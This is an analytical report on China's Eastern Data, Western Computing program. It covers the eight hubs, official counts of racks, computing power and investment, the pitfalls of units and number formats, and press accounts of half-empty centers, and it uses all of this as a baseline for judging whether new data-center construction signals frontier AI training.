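# China's Eastern Data, Western Computing program as a baseline for reading data-center construction

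## The program, its eight hubs and its stated goals

Eastern Data, Western Computing (*dongshu xisuan*) is a national program to build data centers in eight regions of China and shift part of the country's computing work from the crowded east to inland provinces with spare land and electricity. The central government launched it in February 2022. Officials call the eight regions national computing hubs. Within them are ten smaller zones, called data center clusters, where officials direct large new facilities first. Planners designed the program mainly for ordinary cloud services, storage and backup, but since 2025 some hubs, especially Inner Mongolia, have also attracted very large AI data center campuses.

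That mixture makes new construction hard to interpret. A huge data center in Inner Mongolia could be the start of an effort to train one of the world's most capable AI models, or just another product of a policy that Chinese officials wrote before the current AI boom. To tell which, an analyst first needs to know what the policy would produce by itself.

### From Guizhou to a national plan

The program grew out of a provincial experiment in Guizhou, a mountainous southwestern province that was among China's poorest. *Energy and AI Coordination in the ‘Eastern Data Western Computing’ Plan* (2025), published in China Brief by the Jamestown Foundation, a research institute in Washington, covers its political history. Li Zhanshu, then a provincial leader, proposed a development zone called the Gui'an New Area in 2011, and China's cabinet approved it in early 2014. Li later became Xi Jinping's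 chief of staff. Chen Min'er, a close associate of Xi, was Guizhou's governor and then its party secretary between 2012 and 2017. Chen Gang, who had helped oversee Beijing's Zhongguancun technology district, became party secretary of the provincial capital. In 2014, Guizhou held a conference in Zhongguancun to present its big-data strategy to the industry. Tencent, Huawei, Apple and the three state telecom operators have since put data centers in Gui'an.

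China Brief infers from these careers that powerful backers were probably key to Guizhou's place in the national system. That is plausible but hard to test, because Guizhou also had a cool climate, plenty of hydropower and generous tax terms, including a five-year exemption for data centers. Other regions followed similar paths. In Inner Mongolia, China Telecom started a data center south of Hohhot, the capital, in 2011, and the region adopted its own big-data strategy in 2016. Some of the later hub designations therefore formalized what provinces had already begun.

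In December 2020 the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's top economic planner, and three other agencies called for a single nationwide system of data centers. In May 2021 the same four agencies issued the implementation plan, *全国一体化大数据中心协同创新体系算力枢纽实施方案*, which named the eight hubs. Liu (2021), in a briefing for the Japanese bank Mizuho, gives the plan's document number as 709 and its date as May 24, with publication two days later. In February 2022 the agencies completed the layout by approving the hubs and plans for ten clusters. The announcement on gov.cn, the central government's website, grouped the program with three earlier projects: the canals that carry southern water north, the pipeline that carries western gas east and the lines that carry western electricity east.

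### The hubs and the division of work

| Hub | Clusters | Intended role |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | Zhangjiakou | Serves the capital region; sends deferrable work to Inner Mongolia and Gansu |
| Yangtze River Delta | Demonstration zone across Shanghai, Suzhou and Jiaxing; Wuhu | Serves the Shanghai region; sends deferrable work to Gansu and Chengdu-Chongqing |
| Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao | Shaoguan | Serves the southern coast; sends deferrable work to Guizhou |
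| Chengdu-Chongqing | Tianfu; Chongqing | Serves its own large cities; takes some eastern work and passes some on to Gansu and Guizhou |
| Guizhou | Gui'an | National base for deferrable work |
| Inner Mongolia | Horinger, near Hohhot | National base for deferrable work |
| Gansu | Qingyang | National base for deferrable work |
| Ningxia | Zhongwei | National base for deferrable work |

The pairings of sender and receiver come from an NDRC explainer that Huld summarized for foreign investors in *Eastern Data, Western Computing*. Three of the hubs are in the rich east. The fourth, around Chengdu and Chongqing, is geographically western, and Huld counts it as such, but in the 2021 implementation plan the agencies grouped it with the three eastern hubs because it has many users and strong demand. Only the last four hubs in the table fully fit the program's name. The eastern clusters are also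 outside city centers. Zhangjiakou is a windy upland city northwest of Beijing, and China Daily (2022) reported that even the developed regions would gradually move data centers away from their metropolises.

The program assigns work to locations by how much delay it can tolerate, since requests take longer to reach distant computers. The agencies reserved data centers inside cities for the most urgent uses, such as high-frequency trading and connected vehicles, with a one-way delay of at most 10 milliseconds. They set a limit of 20 milliseconds for clusters, which would handle uses such as telemedicine, video calls and industrial control. The clusters in Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia were to give priority to less urgent work, namely back-office processing, offline analysis, storage and backup.

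A signal could travel 4,000 kilometers within the 20-millisecond limit, since light covers about 200 kilometers of optical fiber in a millisecond. *Oceans of data lift all boats*, Groenewegen-Lau's analysis for the Berlin institute MERICS, puts Zhongwei more than 1,200 kilometers from the metropolis its data centers should serve. That distance adds only about 6 milliseconds each way. Poor routes and equipment were the larger obstacle. Groenewegen-Lau put the delay between hubs at about 50 milliseconds in 2022 and cited a government adviser's complaint that data packets often went missing in the northwest.

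The 2021 implementation plan mentions artificial intelligence only once, listing "AI inference", or running a finished model for users, among the uses that need a quick reply. It does not mention training models, although training suits remote sites well because no user is waiting for an answer. The program began encouraging AI chips in its western hubs in October 2023, when six agencies led by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) issued the *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023). That plan called for concentrating "intelligent computing centers", the official term for data centers built around AI chips, in the western hubs and in places with an established AI industry.

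### Why the government wants data centers inland

The first reason officials gave was the shortage of land and energy in the east. In the gov.cn announcement, Sun Wei of the NDRC said that most data centers were in the east, where this shortage threatened their growth, while the west had room and renewable power. Moving work that can wait would free eastern sites for uses that must be close to customers.

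Regional development is at least as strong a motive. Guizhou's officials treated cloud computing as a way out of poverty, and Beijing has tried since 1999 to narrow the gap between the western provinces and the coast. Groenewegen-Lau argues that the program "defies market logic", because companies prefer to process data near their customers, and that Beijing accepts this to spread the digital economy inland and insulate the home market from foreign shocks. The planned spending and capacity support this reading. The NDRC expected construction of the clusters to cost about 400 billion yuan a year, while the whole data center industry had a turnover of 150 billion yuan in 2021. Zhongwei planned to go from 30,000 server racks in 2020 to 720,000 in 2025, with no known customer demand for that many.

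The third goal, the use of surplus renewable power, has become more important over time. Inland provinces have built wind and solar farms faster than the grid can absorb their output, so grid operators regularly order farms to cut production, which is known as curtailment. Data centers run around the clock and can be built next to wind farms. China Brief reports that data centers used 60 percent of the electricity in the Gui'an zone by 2023. In *Are Data Centers the Solution to China’s Renewables Excess Capacity?*, Ma (2026) compares the national energy plan for 2026 to 2030 with its predecessor, which listed data centers as infrastructure to build efficiently. In the new plan, planners treat computing as an electrical load to be placed and managed, and they introduce "green direct connection", a dedicated line from a renewable plant to a user. Ma also finds that the largest clusters are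 in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, which are among the regions with the highest curtailment.

That overlap is a correlation and doesn't show that cheap power decides where companies build. But the change of wording is good evidence of what the government wants. It gives officials a reason to favor large, power-intensive sites in remote, windy places, whatever the computers are used for. Local objections have not always stopped such projects. In dry Zhangjiakou, the authorities built a new cluster near a reservoir despite officials' worries about the water needed for cooling.

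### What a data center contains

A data center is a building or campus full of computers, called servers, that run day and night. The servers sit in racks, which are cabinets about two meters tall. The site also has transformers, backup batteries and diesel generators, cooling equipment to remove heat, and fiber-optic links to the outside.

Engineers describe the size of a site by its IT power, the electrical power available to the computing equipment, excluding cooling and other overhead. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is the total energy a facility uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A site with 100 megawatts of IT load draws 150 megawatts in all at a PUE of 1.5, and 120 at a PUE of 1.2. Cold air lowers PUE by reducing the energy used for cooling. In Inner Mongolia, operators can cool naturally for nearly ten months of the year, according to *China builds national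 computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua.

Chinese officials also measure data-center size in standard racks, a nominal unit of 2.5 kilowatts. Occupancy is the share of racks that hold equipment, and utilization is the share of installed computing capacity that is doing work. A center can have high occupancy and low utilization if its owner has filled the racks but found few customers.

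The equipment in the racks depends on the use. Racks for ordinary cloud computing and storage hold general-purpose processors and disks, which run websites, databases, payment systems and backups. These servers work mostly independently of one another, and a rack typically draws 5 to 10 kilowatts.

AI serving, also called inference, needs AI chips, which are processors specialized for the arithmetic of neural networks, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend series. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, as much as an ordinary rack, so a rack of four such servers needs about 40 kilowatts. Racks of newer Nvidia chips need more than 100 kilowatts, which is too much for air cooling, so operators pipe liquid to the chips. One copy of a model usually fits in a single server or a few racks, so a company can spread its serving over many sites of modest size.

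A frontier training effort uses the same kinds of chips in a different arrangement. A single user gathers tens or hundreds of thousands of them, enough to train a model near the best in the world. During training the chips exchange results at every step, and a slow connection delays them all, so developers normally pack them close together on a very fast internal network. A hundred thousand H100s need roughly 150 megawatts. High power density helps distinguish AI chips from ordinary servers, but it is little help in telling whether the chips are training a model or serving one.

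Computing power is measured in petaflops, each a thousand trillion calculations a second, and exaflops, each a thousand petaflops. According to the glossary in MIIT's action plan, one exaflop takes about 500,000 mainstream server processors. It takes about 1,000 H100s if they calculate with 16-bit numbers, 500 with less precise 8-bit numbers, and some 15,000 with 32-bit numbers. Announcements often omit the number format, which makes their figures ambiguous. For example, Xinhua's *“十五五”开局之年推进算力网建设观察* (2026) reports that the first phase of a center under construction in Qingyang has more than 8,800 racks and up to 108,000 petaflops. That equals about 109,000 H100s if the figure is for 16-bit calculations and about 55,000 if it is for 8-bit. Analysts convert such figures to H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak 8-bit performance of one H100, but they still have to know or guess the original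 format.

### Conditions and targets

The program's numerical goals are scattered over several documents, most with a deadline at the end of 2025.

| Goal | Deadline | Official text |
|---|---|---|
| One-way delay of at most 20 ms for clusters, 10 ms for city data centers | None given | Implementation plan, May 2021 |
| Occupancy of at least 65% and PUE below 1.25 in the clusters of the four high-demand hubs | None given here | Hub approvals, February 2022 |
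| More than 300 exaflops of computing power nationwide, 35% of it for AI | 2025 | Action plan, October 2023 |
| Delay between hub clusters of at most 1.5 times the theoretical minimum | 2025 | Action plan, October 2023 |
| More than 60% of the country's new computing power in the hubs | End of 2025 | Implementation rules, December 2023 |
| PUE of at most 1.2 in hubs, 1.25 in large new data centers generally | End of 2025 | Action plan, July 2024 |
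| More than 80% green power in new hub data centers | End of 2025 | Action plan, July 2024 |
| National occupancy of at least 60% and average PUE below 1.5 | End of 2025 | Action plan, July 2024 |

Some of these figures have become less clear in translation. Huld translates the occupancy condition as "availability" and explains it as the time a center is up and running, but the Chinese term, *shangjialü*, refers to how full the racks are. South China Morning Post's *China aims to bring mega computing network online by next year* presented the green-power goal as 80 percent of the power of the computing centers in the network. The Chinese government's *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划*, the July 2024 action plan on greener data centers, applies the goal only to newly built centers in the hubs.

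The 300-exaflop target was for the whole country, not just the hubs, and China had 197 exaflops in 2022. If 35 percent was to be for AI, officials in late 2023 planned almost two thirds of the capacity for other computing. Ordinary computing would take up an even larger share of the floor space, since an exaflop of general-purpose processors fills far more racks than an exaflop of AI chips. By June 2026, AI capacity alone had reached 2,185 exaflops, according to Xinhua, which did not give the number format.

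The December 2023 rules, issued jointly by five central bodies, tied the program to a national computing network in more detail than earlier documents had. Xinhua's *China accelerates building of national computing power network* (2023) lists the 60 percent share for the hubs alongside broader aims, including cheaper computing and secure core technology. The July 2024 plan repeated the share and added a means of enforcement. New data centers must pass an energy-saving review, in which officials should examine their renewable supply as well as their efficiency.

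The central agencies approved the hubs and the cluster plans, but neither the 2021 implementation plan nor the Chinese government's 2024 plan requires them to approve each project. A permit for a large site in a hub is therefore weak evidence that the central government made a decision about that site. The closest thing to a project approval requirement is the 2024 plan's rule on where to build. Large new data centers should go first to the hub clusters, and "in principle" a city should plan no more of them if it has data centers at least a year old and its overall occupancy is below 50 percent. Local governments are to speed up the energy review and secure the power supply for AI centers that are part of the state's plan for the industry.

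### The national computing network, 2026 to 2030

The program has since become part of a larger plan for a national computing network. In April 2026 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, listed computing among six national networks to be expanded, along with water, electricity, telecommunications, urban pipelines and logistics. The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 also calls for a computing network. At a press conference in June, NDRC spokesperson Li Chao described the layout as eight hubs, ten clusters and three zones that coordinate computing with electricity, and said that delays between the hubs had fallen below 20 milliseconds by the end of 2025. The state portal China.org.cn (中国网) covered the press conference in *国家发改委谈全国一体化算力网建设* (2026).

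Gao Wen, a computer scientist who directs the Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, told Xinhua that using computing power should become as convenient as using electricity. Data centers across the country would join a common network, and customers would use whichever had spare capacity. An official plan for linking them, *算力互联互通行动计划*, schedules common standards for 2026 and basic nationwide connection of public computing resources by 2028. Such a network would share many separate centers among many customers, while a frontier training effort ties up a great many chips for one customer.

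Two figures for the cost are in circulation, one twice as large as the other. In June 2026 Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years on a connected network of AI data centers, according to Nieuws.nl's *China bouwt landelijk netwerk van AI-datacenters* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia*, added that 80 percent of the technology was to be Chinese. On July 31 the NDRC's Jiang Yi gave the official figure, saying that computing networks would receive 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment between 2026 and 2030, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). The two figures need not conflict, because Bloomberg's sources described a draft building plan, whereas Jiang gave an expected total that comes mainly from companies. Jiang's forecast is the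 better figure to cite, though it is not a budget.

Beijing is promoting data-center construction while trying to limit waste. Li Chao said that market forces would play the decisive role. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang toured data centers in Beijing, Hebei and Inner Mongolia in May 2026 and pressed for domestic chips and software. Trivium China's *Ding Xuexiang tours data centers to push compute buildout* (2026) notes that the state has also repeatedly warned local officials against wasteful building. *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (Xiong, 2026) reports that the central authorities again listed the network among their priorities in October. Provinces thus have strong reasons to keep announcing projects, which takes little effort.

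### The baseline and the analyst's two questions

The baseline is the construction an analyst should expect to see if no frontier training effort were under way. An observation is evidence of such an effort only to the extent that it is more likely with the effort than without it. A new 100-megawatt data center beside a wind farm in Horinger, owned by a state telecom operator, would be unsurprising in either case, so it should barely change an analyst's estimate of how likely such an effort is. The baseline also changes over time. A building full of AI chips in Gansu would have stood out in 2022, but after the plans of 2023 and 2024 it no longer does, and an analyst who still uses the 2022 baseline will mistake ordinary construction for evidence of a training effort.

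The first question about any site is whether it holds AI chips. Under MIIT's definition, an intelligent computing center contains AI chips along with ordinary processors, while a plain data center need not contain AI chips. The official label therefore helps answer the question, provided the operator has installed what the label implies.

The other question is whether the site trains a frontier model. The label doesn't show this, because MIIT's definition covers developing, training and running models. Regional totals don't show it either. Trivium China put Inner Mongolia's AI capacity in May 2026 at 277 exaflops, roughly that of a single American campus, xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis. A total that size could be one company's training machine or the sum of dozens of centers that rent out chips by the hour. A data center executive told China Brief in 2024 that a subsidiary in one of the designated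 hubs was probably training AI models on restricted Nvidia chips. If true, this would establish that one site used restricted chips, but not how many there were, who controlled them or how large a model they could train.

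## Official counts of investment, racks and computing power

The National Data Administration, a central agency that began work in 2023, coordinates the hubs and publishes many of the figures on them. In August 2024 its director, Liu Liehong, told a conference in Guizhou that by the end of June the eight hubs had received more than 43.5 billion yuan ($6.1 billion) in direct investment and had more than 1.95 million racks, according to Xinhua's *China invests over $6.1b in major computing hubs* (2024). Capell's *China is spending billions on eight national datacenter hubs* also reports a "utilization rate" of 63 percent.

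Those figures are now out of date. By the end of 2025, China as a whole had more than 13.73 million standard racks in use and 1.59 million petaflops of AI computing power in 16-bit arithmetic, according to *中国已建成智算规模约159万PFlops 位居全球第二* (Zhao, 2026), which draws on the agency's annual review. The rack count reached 15.56 million in June 2026, according to the state broadcaster's *1556万标准机架、智能算力规模全球第二 一批算力项目迎来新进展* (CCTV News, 2026). *截至7月底我国智算总规模达到245万PFLOPS* (Gao and Xiang, 2026) gives the newest AI total, 2.45 million petaflops in 16-bit arithmetic at the end of July 2026. That is roughly triple the 780,000 petaflops Liu gave in August 2025 (China Daily, 2025).

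The hubs accounted for more than 80 percent of the country's new computing power in 2025, according to Zhao, well above the 60 percent target. But this share doesn't show how much computing power moved west, because the hub regions include the country's richest areas. Jiangsu, a coastal province next to Shanghai, had 284 data centers and 88 exaflops at the end of 2025, according to the Jiangsu government's *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026).

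### Hub by hub

In *More Than Meets the AI*, an analysis for the International Centre for Defence and Security (ICDS) in Estonia, Hanso (2025) compiled a progress table from a Chinese trade website. The table below lists those figures alongside newer ones, all in exaflops. It gives the number format only where the officials or Hanso stated it.

| Hub | Reached by 2024 | Local goal at the time | Newer count |
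|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei | Zhangjiakou 22.8 (32-bit) | Zhangjiakou 50 by 2025 | – |
| Yangtze River Delta | – | Wuhu over 45 by 2027 | Jiangsu 88, end of 2025 |
| Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao | Shaoguan 50.6 | 38 outside Shaoguan by 2025 | – |
| Chengdu-Chongqing | Sichuan 15; Chongqing 3 | Sichuan 40 by 2027; Chongqing 35 by 2026 | – |
| Guizhou | 55 | 150 by 2025 | Over 150, 2025 |
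| Inner Mongolia | 50.6 | Horinger 79 by end of 2025 | Horinger 150; whole region 363, August 2026 |
| Gansu | Qingyang 50 | Qingyang 100 by end of 2025 | Qingyang 306, October 2026 |
| Ningxia | 31 (16-bit) | Zhongwei 800 (16-bit) by 2027 | – |

The rows are not comparable. Zhangjiakou probably has more computing power than Ningxia, although its figure is lower, because its figure is in 32-bit arithmetic and Ningxia's is in 16-bit, in which the same AI chips score far higher. Hanso gives 50.6 exaflops for both Shaoguan and Inner Mongolia, which may be a copying error. The Inner Mongolia figure must cover Horinger alone, because Xinhua reports 94 exaflops for the whole region at the end of 2024. Hanso doubts Zhongwei's goal of 800 exaflops, but the goal does appear in Ningxia's official documents.

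It is clearer that computing power is growing than how much there is. Guizhou nearly tripled its computing power in 2025, and more than 90 percent of the total was for AI, according to China Daily (2026). Qingyang has grown fastest. In January 2026 Gansu's governor expected the cluster to exceed 150,000 petaflops, or 150 exaflops, during the year, according to China Daily's *Gansu to speed up data cluster projects, says provincial legislature* (2026). In October CCTV News gave a figure twice as high. CCTV reported at the end of October that Qingyang was about to open another 12,000 racks and that 26 centers were under large-scale construction at Horinger.

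### Investment

Direct investment is money put into the hubs themselves. In the 2024 speech, Liu also said that building the hubs had "driven" more than 200 billion yuan of investment in total, over four times the direct amount. This total is an estimate that depends on which power lines, equipment factories and services an official credits to the program, and an outsider can't check it without knowing what was counted.

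The direct figure, 43.5 billion yuan, is sounder but surprisingly small. The NDRC had expected the clusters to cost about 400 billion yuan a year, which would have come to more than 900 billion by June 2024. The direct figure averages about 22,000 yuan ($3,100) for each of the 1.95 million racks, less than the price of many ordinary servers and far less than that of one H100. It therefore probably leaves out most of the computing equipment. It may also leave out buildings that predate the program, such as the early data centers in Guizhou and Hohhot.

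Local governments prefer to announce the value of signed contracts, which is larger still. Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia between Hohhot and Beijing, has signed 109 computing projects worth more than 700 billion yuan, according to *Once known for grasslands and volcanoes, Ulanqab is emerging as a computing hub* (Zhang, 2026). Such totals can differ widely between reports of the same event. After a computing conference in Hohhot on August 22, 2026, the regional outlet Inner Mongolia News counted 13 signed projects worth 136.1 billion yuan, while Xinhua's *China's Inner Mongolia ramps up green computing, AI service exports* (2026) counted 12 worth 186.46 billion. The difference of 50.36 billion yuan is larger than all the direct investment that Liu announced in 2024.

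Annual fixed-asset investment is a better guide because it measures work done and equipment bought. Guizhou's fixed-asset investment in computing facilities was more than 22 billion yuan in 2025, half of the direct investment Liu reported for all eight hubs in the program's first 28 months. Either spending has sped up a great deal, or the two figures cover different things, or both.

### Racks built and racks in operation

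*数据中心白皮书（2022年）* (2022), from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, uses the national standard rack of 2.5 kilowatts. This unit measures power, so a count of standard racks may differ from the number of physical cabinets. A cabinet of H100 servers that draws 40 kilowatts should count as 16 standard racks.

Local definitions of a standard rack vary. The Shanghai economy and informatization commission's *关于做好2021年本市数据中心统筹建设有关事项的通知* (2021) defines one as 6 kilowatts of IT power, 2.4 times the national figure.

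The power capacity implied by Ulanqab's rack counts depends heavily on how a rack is defined. Zhang reports 720,000 racks built and 460,000 in operation. At 2.5 kilowatts per rack, the city has room for 1.8 gigawatts of equipment and has 1.15 gigawatts in operation. At Shanghai's 6 kilowatts per rack, the figures would be 4.3 and 2.8 gigawatts.

Electricity use provides a check on the rack size. The city's internet data services consumed 4 billion kilowatt-hours in the first half of 2026, up 85 percent on the year before, according to Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026). That is an average of 0.92 gigawatts. Xinhua gives a PUE of about 1.19 for Inner Mongolia's data centers, which would leave roughly 0.78 gigawatts for the computers, about two thirds of the 1.15 gigawatts of nominal power calculated from the smaller rack size. The two figures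 are consistent, because equipment seldom draws its full nominal power and some of the racks opened after June. With 6-kilowatt racks, the equipment would have been drawing less than 30 percent of its nominal power, so the national definition is the better reading.

The other 260,000 racks, about 0.65 gigawatts, are built but not operating. Some idle capacity is normal in a city with 22 computing projects under construction, because operators finish buildings before customers deliver servers. In theory, the idle capacity could power about half a million H100s, so a company could install many AI chips in Ulanqab without putting up a new building, provided that the existing ones had suitable cooling and enough power in each room.

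The 63 percent figure from 2024 needs similar care. An official glossary of data-center terms treats "utilization" as another name for occupancy, so a rack of idle servers counts as used. Officials also have a reason to report high occupancy, since a city below 50 percent is not supposed to plan more large centers. The government's July 2024 action plan went beyond occupancy and called for the hubs to use their computing resources at a rate "significantly" above the national average, but it set no numerical target.

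Capell also reports that the rack total rose from 1.46 million in March 2024 to 1.95 million about three months later, an increase of a third. Builders could hardly have added that many racks so quickly, so the earlier number was probably already out of date in March or covered fewer sites.

### Petaflops and the missing number format

A computing-power total is the sum of what the installed processors could do at full speed. The official glossary defines it as a single figure that includes both general-purpose processors and AI chips. The total can be calculated without running a program, and real work reaches only part of that peak.

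Inner Mongolia's total computing power was 94,000 petaflops at the end of 2024, 237,000 a year later and 363,000 in August 2026, according to Xinhua. The agency doesn't give the number format used for these figures. The table below converts the latest total into H100 equivalents, using the chip's peak of 0.99 petaflops in 16-bit arithmetic and 0.067 in ordinary 32-bit.

| Format assumed | H100s needed for 363,000 petaflops | Power for their servers |
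|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | about 183,000 | 0.23 GW |
| 16-bit | about 367,000 | 0.46 GW |
| Ordinary 32-bit | about 5.4 million | 6.8 GW |

The region's estimated chip count is almost fifteen times higher if its computing power is measured at 32-bit rather than 16-bit precision. The 16-bit reading implies a few large AI campuses' worth of chips, while the 32-bit reading implies more than twice as many H100s as would make up the entire national total.

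Two pieces of evidence favor a 16-bit reading. Inner Mongolia News quotes Ulanqab's deputy mayor as saying that the city's 165,000 petaflops in mid-2026 were 8.7 percent of the national total. That implies about 1.9 million petaflops (1,900 exaflops) nationwide, which falls between the National Data Administration's 16-bit totals for December and July. The industry ministry's figure of 2,185 exaflops for the end of June, which Xiong reported without stating the format, fits the same series.

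Electricity use is the stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on how anyone counts chips. Inner Mongolia News reports that the computing industry on the western Inner Mongolia grid used 4.8 billion kilowatt-hours in the first half of 2026, an average of 1.1 gigawatts. The region then had 315,000 petaflops of computing power. If that figure is for 16-bit computing, it equals about 320,000 H100s, whose servers would draw about 0.4 gigawatts. If it is for 32-bit, it equals 4.7 million H100s, which would need nearly 6 gigawatts, more than five times what the grid supplied to the whole industry. Huawei's chips and older Nvidia ones use more power than an H100 for the same 16-bit work, which would explain part of the gap between 0.4 and 1.1 gigawatts.

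Ordinary servers probably explain much of the rest. Officials classed 297,000 of the 315,000 petaflops, or 94 percent, as AI. The official rule of thumb is 500,000 server processors per exaflop, so the remaining 18,000 petaflops would take 9 million processors. Newer processors are several times faster than the rule assumes, but even 3 million would draw several hundred megawatts, about as much as the AI chips. A region whose computing power is 94 percent AI may therefore still devote a large part of its buildings and electricity to ordinary cloud computing and storage.

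Once the format is settled, Inner Mongolia's growth looks less exceptional, because its total nearly quadrupled in 20 months while the whole country was also growing very quickly. The region had at most 15 percent of national AI capacity at the end of 2025 and just under 14 percent in mid-2026. An analyst who treats its growth this year as a sign of a special project has to explain why its share didn't rise.

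The same test shows a problem with Qingyang's figures. CCTV News reports more than 110,000 standard racks there and 306,000 petaflops, nearly seven times as much computing power per rack as in Ulanqab. At 2.5 kilowatts each, the racks could supply 275 megawatts. If the petaflops are 16-bit, they equal 309,000 H100s, whose servers alone would need almost 390 megawatts. The figures would fit if the petaflops were 8-bit, which would halve the number of chips, or if the chips were more efficient than the H100. Local officials may also be counting physical cabinets as standard racks. That seems to be the case for at least one Qingyang center, whose first phase has 8,800 racks and up to 108,000 petaflops. This is about 12 petaflops per rack, more than H100s could provide on 2.5 kilowatts. Qingyang's total is too uncertain to convert into a number of chips until the units are clear.

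The central government can't yet check all of this itself. Gao and Xiang report that its monitoring platform covered 1.45 million of the 2.45 million petaflops in July, or 59 percent. For the rest, it presumably relies on reports from operators and local governments. Inner Mongolia's mid-2026 total seems to come from such reports, since it is exactly the sum of Horinger's 150,000 petaflops and Ulanqab's 165,000.

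Some places may also count machines located elsewhere. Chongqing's June 2026 computing plan calls for 100,000 petaflops of "dispatchable" AI capacity by 2027 and encourages companies to help build computing bases in Xinjiang, more than 2,000 kilometers away. If Chongqing and Xinjiang both report those machines, anyone who adds up provincial figures will count them twice.

### Successes and failures in the ICDS study

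Hanso concludes that the program has enlarged China's computing capacity and made its data centers greener and more efficient, but that overbuilding, technical obstacles and high costs have left its AI centers underused. As evidence of success, Hanso cites a national total of 268 exaflops (32-bit) in September 2024, which put the country on course for its goal of 300. Hanso also cites a Chinese account from early 2025 that describes eastern computing demand as moving west in an orderly way.

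The efficiency evidence is weaker than it looks. Hanso cites an average PUE of 1.2 at 246 green data centers, but those centers had already earned the label. Zhao gives an average of 1.34 for all of China's very large facilities at the end of 2025. That is better than the 1.5 Hanso reports for Chinese data centers in 2021, but still well above the 1.2 the government wanted in the hubs.

Hanso's account of the failures relies mainly on the Beijing Information and Telecommunication Association, which found that only 34 to 41 percent of racks were in use in the Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei clusters and that many western centers stored data instead of processing it. Chinese analysts nicknamed the result "Eastern Data, Western Storage". The network was part of the problem. A private one-gigabit-per-second line cost about 160,000 yuan a month, three quarters of the total cost of some computing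 jobs, and data from Qingyang went west to Lanzhou before heading east. Customers also sent jobs written for AI chips to centers that had only general-purpose processors, and vice versa.

These occupancy rates are consistent with the 63 percent for the hubs as a whole if the eastern hubs were much fuller. They are good evidence that the program produced half-empty buildings in its first three years. But they date from May 2025 at the latest, so they don't show much about how full the same clusters are at the end of 2026. Qingyang has reported enormous growth since then, and Zhongwei now rewards builders only after they have found customers and installed equipment.

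### Users and purposes

Official counts are good enough to show the scale and direction of construction and which hubs are growing fastest. They don't show who uses the machines, because officials count them by location. Xinhua explains that in Ulanqab a local operator typically builds the data halls and rents them to a large internet company, which buys its own servers, owns the computing power and pays taxes where it is headquartered. The city's computing industry earned only 6.8 billion yuan in 2025. Its petaflop count combines the machines of many tenants, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei.

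One official count gives some indication of how concentrated the chips are. Zhao reports that by the end of 2025 China had built 42 AI computing systems of at least 10,000 chips, the kind of concentration that large-scale training requires. But that threshold is low for a frontier training effort, and the count doesn't include the systems' owners or locations. If each system had exactly 10,000 chips as fast as an H100, they would make up about a quarter of the national AI capacity. The 42 could be one giant system and 41 small ones, or all of medium size.

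Statements about how the computing power is used are just as general. The head of operations at Centrin Data's base in Ulanqab told Xinhua that the base had supported the training of several large models since July 2025, but didn't name a model or a customer. Hanso writes that the program's computing power helps DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, train and run its models. His evidence is a notice from the city of Wuhu about the launch of a DeepSeek model on its cluster. Running a finished model is AI serving and doesn't show that DeepSeek trained anything in Wuhu.

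## Press investigations and fieldwork at half-empty centers

Official counts cover what local governments have built but include little information about how much of it is used. Journalists and researchers have filled part of that gap by visiting sites and interviewing the people who build and run them. *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake*, an article by Irene and Nick in the newsletter ChinaTalk, recounts a much-repeated case from the state-run newspaper Science and Technology Daily. An intelligent computing center was built more than 20 kilometers outside a western city, in an area with cool weather, cheap land and clean energy. Fewer than half of its racks held equipment, and the installed servers used less than 30 percent of their capacity, so less than 15 percent of the planned capacity was in use. Running the center cost more than 30 million yuan ($4.4 million) a year.

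Guancha's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题* (2026) puts the center at about a thousand chips. A frontier training effort would need tens or hundreds of times as many. Huxiu's *警惕算力泡沫* (2026) gives the same figures without naming the newspaper, so all three accounts may rest on a single observation.

Another article on the business site Huxiu, *全国500座智算中心* (2026), describes an unnamed western park with a new hall for 100,000 Chinese-made chips. Less than 20 percent of its racks held equipment, and the park was losing tens of millions of yuan a year. A hall of that capacity could house a frontier training effort, so this case is more troubling than the first for anyone who judges sites by size.

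Other reporting suggests that such cases were common by early 2025. According to Irene and Nick, China Economic Weekly found that February that regions from Ningxia to Xinjiang had rushed to build computing parks in the hope that customers would follow. In March, Caiwei Chen of MIT Technology Review wrote that many new facilities were "sitting empty". AIwire's *China’s Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025) lists Chen's sources as contractors, project managers and an executive at a company that sells AI servers.

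Western data centers were underused before the program began. They were less than half full in April 2022, according to China Electronics News (2022). Wang Jiandong, a planner at the State Information Center, told China Securities Journal that filling them was one of the program's original aims (*“东数西算”算力向西火热挺进*, 2022).

### What a utilization of 30 percent means

National estimates of utilization are about 30 percent. Zhang Jin, a manager at Tencent Cloud, told an industry meeting in Shanghai in 2026 that AI chips in China's intelligent computing centers averaged below 30 percent, and the research institute of the server maker Inspur estimated about the same. In its July article, Huxiu concluded that 70 of every 100 yuan spent on computing power are wasted.

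That conclusion is too strong. Zhang's 30 percent is the share of time chips are busy (about half) multiplied by the share of their rated speed they deliver while busy (about 60 percent). No real workload reaches the rated speed. In *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology regards 40 to 50 percent of the theoretical peak as a good result for a cluster that is training a model. So a frontier training run that never paused could score only 10 to 20 percentage points above the national average that was taken as a sign of idleness.

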